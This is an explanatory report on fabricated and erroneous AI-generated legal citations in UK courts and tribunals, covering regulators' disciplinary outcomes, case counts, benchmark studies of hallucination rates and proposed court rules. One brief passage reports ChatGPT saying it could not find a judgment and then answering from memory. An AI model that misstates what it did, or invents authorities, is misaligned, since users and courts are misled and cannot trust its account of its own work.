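- a statement of truth, either from Mr Elden that he had written it all himself, with or without AI, and checked every fact, summary and reference, or from each other person who had contributed, listing what they had checked, their qualifications and any regulator of their employer

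These conditions are stricter and better designed than anything the *Zzaman* tribunal suggested. A litigant who has to attach the whole judgment will usually discover that an invented case does not exist. The condition is not foolproof, since the barrister in *MS (Bangladesh)* handed a clerk nine pages he had made with ChatGPT. But a litigant who honestly trusts a chatbot is unlikely to produce a document that way, and one who does will find it much harder to claim an honest mistake.

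The last condition addresses a problem in several of these cases, where someone outside the courtroom supplied the false material. Mrs Harber's came from a friend, the Olsens' from their network and Mr Elden's from his accountants. If a similar condition had applied to the Olsens, Kerr would have had either a helper's name or a signed statement that the couple had done the work themselves. But the condition may deter friends and volunteers from helping, although Judge Allatt made clear that helpers need no qualifications.

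Mr Elden's accountants were later a party to a case themselves, *Strauss Phillips & Co Ltd v HMRC*. Tax Journal lists it in 2026 as a decision on costs, unverified AI summaries and unreasonable conduct.

### Other decisions in 2026

A litigant who uses AI can still win. In January 2026 the tax tribunal allowed the appeal in *R Huish v HMRC*, which Tax Journal lists under the taxpayer's use of AI. It concerned the same child benefit charge that Mr Zzaman had failed to overturn. Neither result proves that AI helped or harmed the taxpayer's case.

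Omar Rafique, the former director of a restaurant in Worthing, lost his appeal against a demand from HMRC for more than £51,200. City AM's *Tax judge criticises ‘fabricated AI cases’ cited in appeal against HMRC* reports that he avoided contempt proceedings over the hallucinated material in his appeal. Ross Martin's *AI hallucinates at the FTT again* describes a decision in which the tribunal refused to revive an appeal after repeated breaches of its orders. The tribunal thought it understandable that an unrepresented litigant might turn to AI, but the appeal had no reasonable prospect of success and would have used up scarce public resources.

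Most of these cases are about tax, but the problem extends well beyond it. Employment tribunals account for about a quarter of Lee's list, more than any other court or tribunal. The entries he added in October 2026 include two family cases, *A v R (Recognition of Divorce)* and *S and T (Children: Domestic Abuse)*. A false authority in a dispute about a child could harm someone who had no part in the litigation. Lee opens his article by quoting a call for "extreme caution" when a litigant in person cites earlier cases.

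### How lenient should courts be?

Sir Colin Birss, who became Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice, on 1 November 2026, has made a good case for tolerance. *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* (Rose, 2026) reports a speech in which he said that a real lawyer would be far better than a chatbot, but that many people using chatbots "would never see a real lawyer". The help they get from chatbots is better than what they had before. Judges often find that AI has helped litigants explain themselves more clearly and make more relevant points.

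Severe penalties might lead people with honest claims to give up a useful tool, or to keep using it and hide the fact. Mr Gunnarsson's experience also suggests that courts share some responsibility, because a tribunal that asks a layman for a skeleton argument in 2025 should expect him to use a chatbot for help writing it.

When that help goes wrong, other people have to spend time checking it. In *Bandla*, the SRA's lawyers had to search for 27 cases and list the results. Judge Allatt read two entire decisions, of nine and eleven pages, to establish that neither was about striking out, and pointed out that tribunal time is a public resource. The litigant may suffer as well. The *Zzaman* tribunal warned that AI can raise people's expectations of cases that are going to fail. Birss mentioned the danger that AI may mask a litigant's lack of mental capacity. A judge who reads a fluent document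 may not realise that the person who filed it is unable to conduct a case.

Kerr's approach in *Olsen* seems the fairest response to these competing concerns. Ignorance is a good reason not to punish somebody, but it does not justify making their opponent pay to search for a fictitious case. It also stops being an excuse once the other side writes to say that the case does not exist, as the SRA did in *Bandla*.

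Costs orders come only after the damage is done, and an order against someone living on benefits may never be paid. It would be better to reduce the amount of false material that reaches the courts.

### Five pages

Birss has proposed limiting a litigant's explanation of their case to perhaps five pages, with as many exhibits as they like, an idea he called "incredibly simple". The Supreme Court, the Court of Appeal and some business courts already have page limits, but most lower courts, where people without lawyers usually appear, have none. "I think there's something to be done there, and I propose to do it," he said. The Civil Justice Council is separately looking at the challenges that litigants in person pose.

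A limit on length would deal well with overlong documents. Shortly before the speech, a litigant in person had filed a 300-page skeleton argument. The effort of writing at length used to discourage most people, but AI has largely removed it. AI tools are also good at shortening text, so even someone who could not have written five clear pages unaided should not find the limit hard to meet.

A five-page limit would do much less about false citations. Nine invented tax decisions fit easily into five pages. The Olsens' invented case appeared in a two-page summary in their bundle of authorities, which might count as an exhibit and so not be subject to the limit. A short document should contain fewer citations and so take less time to check, but somebody still has to check them.

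The limit would work better combined with the first *Elden* condition, which requires the litigant to attach the full judgment in every case cited. The judgments could be attached as exhibits, so the two rules would not conflict. The judge would then have a short argument and the means to test it, and the litigant would have to consult a genuine source of law before the hearing. For a litigant like Mrs Harber, the form would also need to list the addresses of the free websites.

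## What the regulators did after referral

A litigant in person who cites a fictitious case can lose money, and a lawyer who does so can also lose the right to practise. A judge who refers a lawyer to a regulator is only asking it to investigate. The regulator may find nothing worth pursuing. If it brings a serious case, an independent tribunal decides whether the lawyer committed misconduct and what the penalty should be.

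### From referral to penalty

The SRA investigates solicitors and can end less serious cases itself. Legal Futures' *Rebukes for solicitors over inadequate service and not passing on cash* describes the SRA's rebuke of a partner whose incompetent work on a divorce led to costs orders against her client, her firm and herself. The SRA can also settle cases by agreement, as it did with an employee of the law firm Irwin Mitchell, who accepted an order restricting solicitors from employing him (Solicitors Regulation Authority, 2025). Such orders could matter in AI cases, because people who are not solicitors drafted some of the false citations.

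The SRA takes more serious cases to the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, which first certifies that there is a case to answer. The tribunal decides the facts on the balance of probabilities, whereas a court must be sure before it finds contempt, so the tribunal could find against a lawyer whom a court would have cleared. In a 2026 case about the law firm Dentons, the Court of Appeal held that a breach of the rules is misconduct only if competent and reputable solicitors would regard the conduct as serious enough.

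The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal can clear a solicitor, impose a fine, suspend them or strike them off. Legal Futures' *SDT clears solicitor at personal injury firm over success fee deductions* reports that complete acquittals are rare and that the firm's principal was fined £8,000. A solicitor can appeal to the High Court as of right, as Bandla tried to do seven years late. The SRA can also appeal, and has appealed against a suspension the tribunal imposed in October 2025.

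The Bar Standards Board (BSB) brings charges against barristers. The Bar Tribunals and Adjudication Service (BTAS), which the BSB (2026) describes as independent of it, appoints the panels that decide them. BTAS's *Report of Finding and Sanction* (2026) covers the case of a barrister who had worked as a solicitor. A panel of a judge, two barristers and two lay members graded his culpability and the harm, identified the corresponding range of penalties, and adjusted for aggravating features and the suspension he had already received as a solicitor. He may not apply for a barrister's practising certificate for nine months.

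Penalties for barristers vary widely. One who spoke to the opposing client without his lawyer present received a reprimand, a £2,000 fine and an order to shadow an experienced practitioner for six months, according to Legal Futures' *Barrister who switched from crime to family*. The Bar Standards Board (2026) announced in April that another had been disbarred for dishonestly misleading the Family Court about whether a child had changed nursery. Neither case involved AI, but they suggest that a barrister who cited fictitious cases could be fined for carelessness but disbarred for dishonesty.

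### The lawyers referred in 2025

By early December 2026, neither the SRA nor the BSB seems to have published a disciplinary outcome for any of these lawyers:

| Lawyer | Regulator | How the case reached the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah Forey | BSB | High Court referral, June 2025, and her own report |
| Victor Amadigwe | SRA | High Court referral, June 2025 |
| Abid Hussain | SRA | High Court referral, June 2025, and his own report |
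| Muhammad Mujeebur Rahman | BSB | Upper Tribunal referral, August 2025, after one in January over other concerns |
| Tahir Mohammed | SRA and IAA | His own report, October 2025 |
| Zubair Rasheed | SRA | Upper Tribunal referral, November 2025 |

Articles about the referrals include Law360's *Bar Council Flags AI Pitfalls After High Court Rebuke*, Solicitor News' *Immigration barrister referred to watchdog over phantom ChatGPT case law* and the Law Society of Ireland's *Solicitors under probe after false citations*. Robbie reported in October 2025 that Chowdhury Rahman, the other immigration barrister, could face a disciplinary investigation, but there is no public sign of what happened next. The 2026 cases, including those of AML Legal and Pinsent Masons, are even more recent.

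Eighteen months without a result is not unusual. The barrister in the nursery case was disbarred 22 months after the hearing at which she misled the court, even though she admitted every charge. The barrister who had worked as a solicitor also admitted his charges, and the solicitors' tribunal had already made findings about the same events, but his penalty still took another 15 months. In the case the SRA is now appealing, the events ended in April 2021, the decision to prosecute came in June 2024 and the tribunal ruled in October 2025.

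Some of the 2025 cases may also be further along than the regulators have made public. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (2026) decided in November 2025 to prosecute Abhishek Kumar, the foreign lawyer whose case is described below, but did not publish that decision until April 2026. In the case now under appeal, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (2025) took 15 months to publish its decision. The lack of published outcomes is therefore poor evidence that the regulators are lenient, or even that they have not yet decided to prosecute anyone.

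The Bar Tribunals and Adjudication Service removes findings from its website after two years unless they led to suspension or disbarment. Reprimands and fines for false citations will therefore disappear while suspensions and disbarments remain, so a search of the site some years from now would make the Bar's tribunals look harsher than they were.

### The foreign lawyer who defended himself with AI

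The first disciplinary decision on false AI-generated citations concerned Kumar, a registered foreign lawyer (a lawyer qualified abroad whom the SRA registers and regulates). No judge had referred him over the citations. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal (2026) heard his case on 29 July and issued its judgment on 25 August.

The SRA originally brought disciplinary proceedings against Kumar over a criminal conviction unrelated to AI. Kumar had acted for a man in his immigration applications, so he knew that the man had no right to work in the United Kingdom. He employed him anyway and paid him in cash. Home Office investigators found out in August 2020. Kumar eventually pleaded guilty, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to a 12-month community order with 150 hours of unpaid work.

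Kumar represented himself. On 12 March 2026 he filed a written defence citing these four cases:

| Case as cited | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| *SRA v Chan* [2020] EWHC 1502 (Admin) | The real case dates from 2015 and has a different number |
| *SRA v James, MacGregor & Naylor* [2018] EWCA Civ 1420 | The number belongs to an intellectual property case |
| *SRA v Day* [2018] EWHC 2726 (Admin) | He cited it on whether a penalty is proportionate, which the court did not consider |
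| *Baxendale-Walker v Law Society* [2007] EWCA Civ 233 | He cited it for the SRA's duty to act fairly, but it concerned the costs of disciplinary proceedings |

The SRA's barrister noticed the errors on 8 April. The SRA wrote to Kumar the same day, directed him to *Ayinde* and asked for copies of the cases. He replied the next day, admitting that he had used AI and apologising, in an email he had also used AI to write. The email contained a quotation attributed to *James* that the SRA could not find in the judgment, and quoted the word "prosecutor" as if from *Baxendale-Walker*, where it does not appear. On 13 April he admitted using AI for the email too, and said that he lacked the expertise to check the AI's output.

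All four cases are real, although Rose (2026), *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*, gives a different impression, as does the tribunal's own summary, which mentions "non-existent cases". The false material described in the judgment consists of wrong numbers, invented quotations and propositions that the cases do not support. The tribunal decided that typing errors in citations were not serious enough to be misconduct. Its own judgment is inconsistent about the number of *James*, giving it as 3058 when correcting Kumar and as 2058 when relying on the case.

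Kumar argued that *Ayinde* did not apply to him because he was not a solicitor. He also said that he was not in practice at the time and considered himself a member of the public. The tribunal replied that he was a regulated lawyer who had to meet his profession's standards. It saw no difference in principle between sending false material to a court, a disciplinary tribunal or a regulator. Its reasoning rules out the argument that lawyers who represent themselves should receive the tolerance that courts show to litigants in person.

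The SRA did not allege dishonesty. The tribunal found that Kumar had misled it and acted without integrity, but its reasoning on integrity is thin. It relied on his admissions, although he had admitted only the errors and a failure to uphold the administration of justice, and had expressly denied lacking integrity.

### How much the false citations weighed

The tribunal struck Kumar off and said it would have done so for the conviction alone or for the false citations alone. It gave "very substantial weight" to his having repeated the misconduct after the SRA explained his errors. The SRA's own barrister suggested that Kumar's acting for himself rather than for a client was a mitigating feature. The tribunal accepted that this reduced the actual harm, but refused to treat it as mitigation because Kumar stood to benefit from his misconduct. It also did not consider the medical evidence strong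 enough to excuse him.

In principle, a lawyer can be struck off over false citations without any finding of dishonesty. But the conviction was enough to strike this lawyer off, so the tribunal never had to do so for false citations alone. A panel facing that decision might hesitate if the lawyer had cited real cases, harmed no client and been caught before anyone relied on the material. The tribunal stressed that each case would depend on its facts and that it was not limiting what later panels could decide.

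The solicitors' tribunal's emphasis on repetition after a warning is the part of its decision most likely to matter in other cases. Of the lawyers referred in 2025, Muhammad Rahman comes closest to that conduct, since he used ChatGPT again after the judges had handed him *Ayinde*. But a Bar panel would decide his case, and it need not follow the solicitors' tribunal. Abid Hussain reported himself and responded much better than Kumar, but he had cited non-existent cases. The tribunal suggested that, depending on the facts, this may differ in seriousness from giving wrong citations.

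*Kumar* is also a poor guide to how long the other cases will take. The hearing came less than five months after Kumar's false defence, because he was already before the tribunal, the evidence was his own documents and he admitted what he had done. Investigators in the other cases may have to establish who wrote a document, what a supervisor knew and whether an explanation was true.

### Forty-two reports and a warning

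The Law Gazette reported in August that the SRA had received 42 reports of potential wrongdoing involving AI between July 2025 and July 2026, and that some investigations were continuing. Some of the reports came from senior judges and others from solicitors reporting themselves, according to Global Legal Post's *SRA issues AI hallucination warning after 42 reports of potential misuse*.

The figure covers breaches of confidentiality and failures of supervision as well as inaccurate citations, so it is not a count of fictitious authorities. It also covers a period that begins after the High Court's referrals of June 2025. The SRA did not say how many cases it had closed or intended to prosecute, which would have shown much more about the consequences.

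The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) released the figure alongside a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), dated 17 August. The SRA says solicitors should be sure that every case they cite is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation, and advances their argument, and that blaming the AI is not a suitable defence. It reminds supervisors that they may have broken the rules themselves if false citations reach a court without adequate review, and that a firm's compliance officer must take reasonable steps to ensure that supervision works.

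Little of this is new. The SRA had already warned of "highly plausible but incorrect results" and non-existent cases in an earlier report on AI, according to the legal news site RollOnFriday. The notice adds that the SRA will take it into account when exercising its powers, and that a solicitor who fails to have proper regard to it risks disciplinary action.

The notice lets firms decide how to meet the standards. It does not, for example, require a second person to look up every citation, as Amadigwe's law centre now does. A firm's own policy may not be enough, as Pinsent Masons found. Whether the notice leads to the "practical and effective measures" that the High Court wanted will depend on how the SRA enforces it.

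### The Bar's new guidance

The Bar Standards Board (BSB, 2026) named *Ayinde* as one of its reasons for issuing new guidance on 18 May. Taddia (2026), in *Treat Agentic AI With 'Absolute Caution,' BSB Guidance Warns*, called the BSB the first major legal regulator in England and Wales to publish detailed guidance on AI. The BSB's *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technologies* (2026) applies the existing duties, as Spencer West's *The BSB’s new AI guidance* (2026) points out, and creates no separate code for AI. The guidance expects even barristers who never use AI to have a basic understanding of it.

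The BSB treats the use of an AI tool as outsourcing, which leaves the barrister responsible for the result. Barristers should check AI output independently before using it, and relying on it without doing normal legal research may amount to recklessly misleading others.

Barristers should also weigh the risks posed by the purpose of the work, the way they use the tool, and the tool itself. Legal research and specialist legal tools each count as medium risk, while court submissions and drafting count as high. The BSB does not explain how to combine these ratings. A barrister who uses a specialist tool to find cases for a skeleton argument would be wise to go by the highest rating.

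The BSB's advice on records could make the most difference to discipline. It expects barristers to keep proper records, which may include logs of their AI use and the prompts they typed, and to answer honestly when the BSB or a court asks about their use of AI. Judge Mullen had such records from Pinsent Masons, while the High Court did not even have Forey's list of cases. These records will help a barrister prove an honest mistake, but they will also make it harder to deny using AI.

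The guidance also partly answers a question the High Court left open in *Al-Haroun*, whether a barrister who reads a client's false citations must speak up. Barristers who suspect a client's material comes from AI need not examine it in depth, but should consider whether the client understands its limitations and explain the risks. The BSB does not require them to look up the cases.

After *Ayinde*, the Bar Council also revised its guidance to cover AI tools made for lawyers and to note that the Inns of Court libraries hold authoritative sources. Each new document makes ignorance a weaker excuse. Kumar told the tribunal that he had been out of practice and "unaware of recent regulatory warnings", but the excuse failed even though the SRA had not yet issued its August notice.

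## How often false authorities appear, and how often AI tools produce them

The SRA's 42 reports cover only one year and only the lawyers it regulates. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a running list of court cases. He knew of two or three in the UK in February 2025, when he first wrote about the subject, and at least 31 by the time of a later article for Counsel magazine. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) lists the 76 he had found by 3 September 2026, and he had 100 eight weeks later.

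### What the UK counts include

Lee provisionally divides the 100 entries by court as follows:

| Court, tribunal or office | Entries |
|---|---|
| Employment Tribunal | 24 |
| First-tier Tribunal | 21 |
| High Court | 17 |
| Upper Tribunal | 16 |
| UK Intellectual Property Office, including appeals | 7 |
| County Court | 5 |
| Family Court | 3 |
| Sheriff Appeal Court (Scotland) | 2 |
| Court of Appeal | 1 |
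| Employment Appeal Tribunal | 1 |
| First-tier Tribunal for Scotland, Tax Chamber | 1 |
| Sheriff Court (Scotland) | 1 |
| Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal | 1 |

Litigants in person account for 64% of the entries, 18% involve lawyers or their teams, and 18% are mixed or unclear. The litigant-in-person category includes companies without a lawyer and lawyers representing themselves. Some entries are hard to place because an adviser prepared the papers for someone who then appeared alone, as in *Elden*.

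The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reached a much lower figure. It searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's report. The two counts differ in almost every respect:

| | Lee | The Bureau |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 entries | At least 25 cases |
| Area | The whole UK | England and Wales |
| Period | All years to 28 October 2026 | 2026, as reported on 26 November |
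| What counts | False citations and other AI-related errors | Undisclosed AI use or any other problem with AI tools |
| Certainty | Confirmed, suspected and disputed | Cases the Bureau considered affected |

The Bureau's definition is in one way wider than Lee's. Its cases include AI-generated witness statements, and one in which a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot for a tear-jerking victim statement. A wider definition should produce a higher total, so the shorter period and smaller area must have lowered the Bureau's count. But Lee added up to 69 of his entries after the Counsel article, which suggests another factor. The Bureau may have looked mainly at courts, whereas tribunals account for 64 of Lee's 100 entries.

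Lee's total also depends on how he works. Readers send him judgments, and he now has more readers, so an entry added in October may concern a much older document. He counts research entries, which are not always separate judgments. Some judges also omit details that would help him. One he quotes did not name the suspected fakes, fearing that a language model would pick them up from the published decision and cite them again.

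Neither count gives a rate, because nobody has recorded a denominator, such as the number of documents people filed with AI's help. The numerator is also incomplete because, like Charlotin's, it misses fakes that went unnoticed or unpublicised. The County Court has five entries and the High Court has 17, although the County Court hears far more claims. The most likely reason is that County Court judgments seldom go online.

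The SRA's figure also suggests that a fair number of incidents reach the regulator without appearing in a judgment. The SRA received 42 reports in a single year, though not all concerned citations, while Lee has 18 entries for lawyers of all kinds over the whole period.

For the same reason, the 64% does not show that litigants in person are more careless than lawyers, as Lee warns. That comparison would require knowing what share of AI-assisted documents comes from people without lawyers, and in some tribunals that share may well be above 64%.

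### The first tests of AI tools

Controlled tests can measure an error rate because the researchers know how many questions they asked. The best-known early test is *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), by Matthew Dahl and colleagues, who asked public chatbots about American federal court cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that in that study GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%.

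In one task, the researchers gave a model the citation and year of a real case and asked for its main holding, the point of law it decided. They marked many of the answers by checking whether two answers from a model agreed, without looking at the judgment. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 answers from this task by hand and found only 42 correct. These failures are mostly false accounts of real cases, so they do not mean that 58% of the cases a chatbot cited in 2024 were imaginary.

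Varun Magesh and colleagues, including Dahl, then tested specialist legal research products in *Hallucination-Free?*, first released in 2024. These products search a database of legal material and give the results to a language model, which writes the answer. The researchers fixed their plan in advance so that they could not later choose an analysis to flatter or damn the products. Demir (2026) reports in *Commit or Abstain?* that the products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, though vendors had marketed some of them as free of hallucinations.

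Both sets of figures are out of date because the models tested are several generations old. Lawyers who still quote 58% or 33% as the risk of using AI today are wrong. The figures remain useful for explaining *Harber* and *Mata*, which date from the same period.

### Tests on English law

AI tools have been tested less on English law than on American law. The law firm Linklaters wrote 50 hard questions in ten practice areas, of the kind a specialist two years after qualifying should be able to answer. Senior lawyers marked each answer out of 10, with five marks for substance, three for citations and two for clarity. In October 2023 the best model, Google's Bard, scored 4.4, and some citations were fictional. Linklaters' *UK – The LinksAI English law benchmark* reports that in the second round, in early 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 6.4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 scored 6.0. Better citations accounted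 for part of the improvement. The firm still advised against using either model for English legal advice without expert supervision.

*Place Matters* covers the everyday problems that litigants in person bring. The researchers took 100 scenarios about housing, work, family, crime and traffic from Reddit posts, and set each in London, Los Angeles and Sydney. They put them to three models from late 2024, ten times each, and used the most common answer. Lawyers then compared the model's summary of the law with the provision it had cited.

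| City | Answers with any error | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

The models invented few of the laws, and some of the minor errors were trivial, such as a reference that was off by one sub-paragraph. But a Londoner who relied on the answer would have been seriously wrong about the law more than a third of the time. The answers for London drew on 78 different laws, compared with 37 for Los Angeles, so there were more laws to confuse.

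The researchers also found that a model was much more likely to be right when it gave the same answer every time. The correlation between consistency and error was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Google's changing answers about *Horleston* fit this pattern. Asking twice is a quick way to spot a possible error, though a model can repeat a mistake.

In a more recent UK test, the consumer group Which? put 40 questions on money, health, travel and legal matters to six AI tools, including Google's AI summaries. TechRound gives the scores out of 100, which range from 55 for Meta AI to 71 for Perplexity, with ChatGPT at 64. The scores combine all the topics and several qualities, so it is impossible to work out a citation error rate from them.

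The English tests that looked at citations used models that newer ones have long since replaced, and the evidence on recent models comes mostly from other countries' law.

### Newer models, with and without search

Liu and colleagues asked eight successive ChatGPT models, each the free default in its day, to draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. They checked more than 8,000 American case citations on a free database and on Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name and reference did not match. The hallucination rate was around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models and fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024. It then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025.

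Even a low error rate per citation can put false citations in many documents. If a document has ten citations and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false citation is 1 − (1 − *r*)¹⁰, where *r* is the error rate per citation. That gives about 94% at GPT-3.5's rate, 12% at GPT-4o's and 49% at GPT-5.1's. Real errors probably cluster in a few documents, which would lower these figures somewhat.

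How accurately a model cites cases from memory also depends heavily on the question. Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, tested 21 models on American cases without any search tool. On tasks that required recalling particular authorities, 20 of them gave specific but wrong or poorly matching answers more than 94% of the time. The difference in tasks helps explain why Liu's figure was much lower, at 6.57%. A model drafting freely can choose cases it recalls accurately, whereas Chen and colleagues decided which cases it had to find. Someone who asks a chatbot for "the case that says my landlord must do this" is also asking for a particular case, which is the harder task.

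Access to search greatly reduces invented citations. *NitiBench+*, from November 2026, tested 33 models on questions about Thai statutes. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models and two open models from DeepSeek invented no or almost no citations. Some small open models still invented around 19% of the sections they cited, because they seldom or never used the tool. These results are the best available sign of what a current model can do, and they are very good. But the test used a fixed collection of statutes, which is easier to search than English judgments that are scattered and incomplete, where a model must find the right paragraph.

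Searching for precedent is itself a weak point for AI tools in UK law. *UK-PRBENCH* (2026) uses 64,284 judgments held by the National Archives to test whether search models can put the most relevant paragraph of precedent at the top of their results. The models did so relatively rarely. This kind of failure leads to citations of real cases that do not support the point. According to Demir, that problem appears in 933 of the 2,203 matters worldwide that Charlotin had listed by 19 October 2026.

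Two tests from 2025 compared tools in ordinary use. For Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers and librarians marked answers to 200 American research questions without knowing who or what had written them. ChatGPT with web search and three specialist products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and lawyers working without AI scored 69%. The specialist products scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their sources. Vals AI did not report how many cases any of them invented, and it let vendors withdraw before publication, so the weakest products may be missing. It noticed that ChatGPT sometimes said it could not find a judgment and then answered from memory. In Australia, the law firm Allens found that GPT-4o did worse overall with web search off, although on some questions the search results seemed to dilute the answer.

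Demir tested how models respond when the right authority is missing. He gave them a passage from an American judgment and asked which of several holdings the court had cited. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions he had replaced the right holding with a wrong one, so the correct answer was "none". Six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. These were mainly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the result is weak evidence of how the strongest models behave, though it may be better evidence for the models people can use for free.

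All such rates depend on the database used for checking. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the same AI-written text twice against one national registry of decisions, ten weeks apart. The measured hallucination rate fell from 15–21% to 0.1–1.1% because the later copy of the registry was fuller. The ranking of the four systems also changed. Liu and colleagues used Westlaw as well as a free database, so their figures should be less affected. If a study counts authorities it cannot find as invented, the true rate could be far lower than the published one.

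### Why more cases can appear as tools improve

Lee had found about 31 cases by the time of the Counsel article, then added 24 in eight weeks in the autumn of 2026. This pace is more informative than the growth of his list, since a running total can only go up. Charlotin's worldwide figures for new cases fell during 2026, which makes the UK increase harder to explain, though it may be less so if Lee is partly catching up with older decisions.

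Wider use of AI is the best-supported explanation for the increase. Today's Wills and Probate's *Legal AI tool LawY '30% more accurate' than ChatGPT and Gemini* cites reports that 61% of UK lawyers were using AI, up from 41% earlier the same year. That article promotes a product and leaves out litigants in person, who make up most of Lee's list. The evidence about them is anecdotal but consistent. Law360's *Property Lawyers Battle Flood Of AI-Generated Claims* describes a surge of long and often meritless challenges. The president of the Law Society, Brett Dixon, told the Guardian that AI tools turn what a lawyer would write in three pages into "a rambling 60 pages". Liu and colleagues found that newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check.

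The following example uses invented round numbers to show how these changes combine:

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted documents | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Citations in each | 5 | 10 |
| Citations in total | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Share that the tool gets wrong | 10% | 2% |
| False citations in drafts | 500 | 2,000 |
| Share that users remove before filing | 60% | 50% |
| False citations filed | 200 | 1,000 |
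| Share that a court notices and records | 5% | 10% |
| False citations recorded | 10 | 100 |

The tool's error rate fell by four fifths, yet the courts received five times as many false citations and recorded ten times as many. The number of false citations in drafts rises whenever the volume of citations grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls. Here the volume grew twentyfold and the error rate fell to a fifth, so the number quadrupled. If the volume had only tripled, the number would have fallen to 300.

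Detection has almost certainly improved (the last step in the table), though nobody has measured the improvement. Judges have known what to look for since *Ayinde*. Solicitors Journal's *AI and the evolving risks to justice* notes that official guidance from October 2025 tells judges who suspect a chatbot wrote a document to ask what checks the party made.

Software may soon help detect false citations, but it is not ready to replace a human reader. Liu and colleagues had AI systems look for errors in 390 excerpts, most of them from American appeal documents in which the researchers had planted false citations. GPT-5, working step by step with search tools, found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the Opus 4.8 model, found 63% of the errors, and 76% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Weaker systems tended to treat a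 real case as fake if it was missing from the free database. The study also found more than ten citation errors that people had made before chatbots existed.

Older and free tools explain some of the gap between the best test results and what judges see. Someone using a paid model with search in late 2026 faces a very different risk from someone using a small free one, and a judgment may concern a document drafted a year earlier. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* adds that people who describe their problem in lay terms, or start from a popular misconception, plausibly get more hallucinations than the researchers did with their tidy questions.

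The idea that people check less as tools improve is the least documented explanation, but there is a simple reason to expect it. Suppose a user looks up five citations at random. At GPT-3.5's error rate of 25%, all five would be genuine only 24% of the time, so the user would usually find a false one. At 1.23%, all five would be genuine 94% of the time, and the user would reasonably conclude that the tool was reliable and stop checking. Lord Sales, a Supreme Court judge, worries that in the longer term people will "gradually lose the ability to know" when the machine is wrong.

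Wider use probably does most of the work, with detection next. The available figures do not allow anyone to divide the rise between them.

### Do penalties deter?

Liu and colleagues think that penalties have not solved the problem. They point to more than 1,000 affected filings, a number that grew each year while American judges raised their sanctions. They also cite one judge's remark that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". The pattern looks similar in the UK, where most of Lee's entries came after *Ayinde* and the Upper Tribunal saw a considerable increase in the months after that judgment.

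This is good evidence that penalties have not stopped false citations, but poor evidence that they have had no effect, because nobody knows how many there would have been without them. If half of all careless lawyers had started checking their citations because of *Ayinde*, a tenfold rise in AI use would still have hidden the improvement. Penalties also raise the count directly, because a judge who orders an explanation and publishes a ruling creates an entry for Lee, where an earlier judge might have ignored the citation.

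Timing is also a problem because most of Lee's dates are those of decisions. The documents came earlier, and some, including Muhammad Rahman's and Tahir Mohammed's, came before *Ayinde*.

Figures for lawyers alone would help, since lawyers are the ones who risk referral. In the United States, according to Liu and colleagues, the share of cases that come from people without lawyers has risen every year. Lawyers becoming more careful could explain this, but so could more members of the public using chatbots. Lee's 18% is a single figure for the whole period, so it cannot show a trend.

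A penalty can deter only those who know about it and realise that they are at risk. Newton had not heard of *Ayinde* a month after the judgment, and the senior associate at Pinsent Masons did not know that AI tools could hallucinate. Litigants in person are even less likely to read High Court judgments. Liu and colleagues share the worry that heavy sanctions will discourage these litigants from using AI, especially where they cannot check its output. That danger is greater in the United States, where free databases have more gaps. They contrast the United States with Canada, where a tribunal could fairly expect "a simple search on CanLII", the free national database. England is closer to Canada, at least for the higher courts, because it has Find Case Law and BAILII.

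An audit would show both how often false authorities appear and whether deterrence is working. It would involve taking a random sample of skeleton arguments filed before and after June 2025, separating those filed by lawyers from those filed by litigants in person, and looking up every citation.

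## Declarations, certificates and other proposed court rules

Nobody has carried out such an audit, so rule-makers have to work from argument and individual cases. For documents that argue the law, their three main options are to rely on lawyers' existing duties, to make lawyers declare when they have used AI, or to make them certify that every authority is real, whatever tool they used to find it.

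### What each option offers, and what it costs

Existing duties cover the problem, and the courts have the powers to enforce them. *Deploying artificial intelligence responsibly*, a response to the English consultation described below, argues that the decisive question is who is responsible for a document, "not what generated the words" in it. A lawyer is responsible for the document whether they relied on a trainee, ran short of time or used a language model. On this view, further regulation is unnecessary.

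The weakness of this approach is that the same duties already applied to every lawyer whose false citations have reached a judge since 2023. Some of them, such as Newton and the senior associate at Pinsent Masons, needed an explanation of their existing duties rather than new duties.

A declaration of AI use helps a judge decide which documents to check first. Some American courts already require one, and the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, an interim report of February 2026, gives two examples. In the federal court for the Northern District of Texas, anyone who prepares a brief with generative AI must disclose this on the first page, and the judge can ask which parts the AI produced. José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, requires lawyers and litigants in person who use generative AI to tell him exactly which passages it generated, which tool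 they used and how, and to certify that they have verified every citation.

*MS (Bangladesh)* is the best English example of what a declaration might achieve. Muhammad Rahman knew he had used ChatGPT for his grounds of appeal. If he had declared this on the first page, the First-tier judge might have looked up *Y (China)* before giving permission to appeal.

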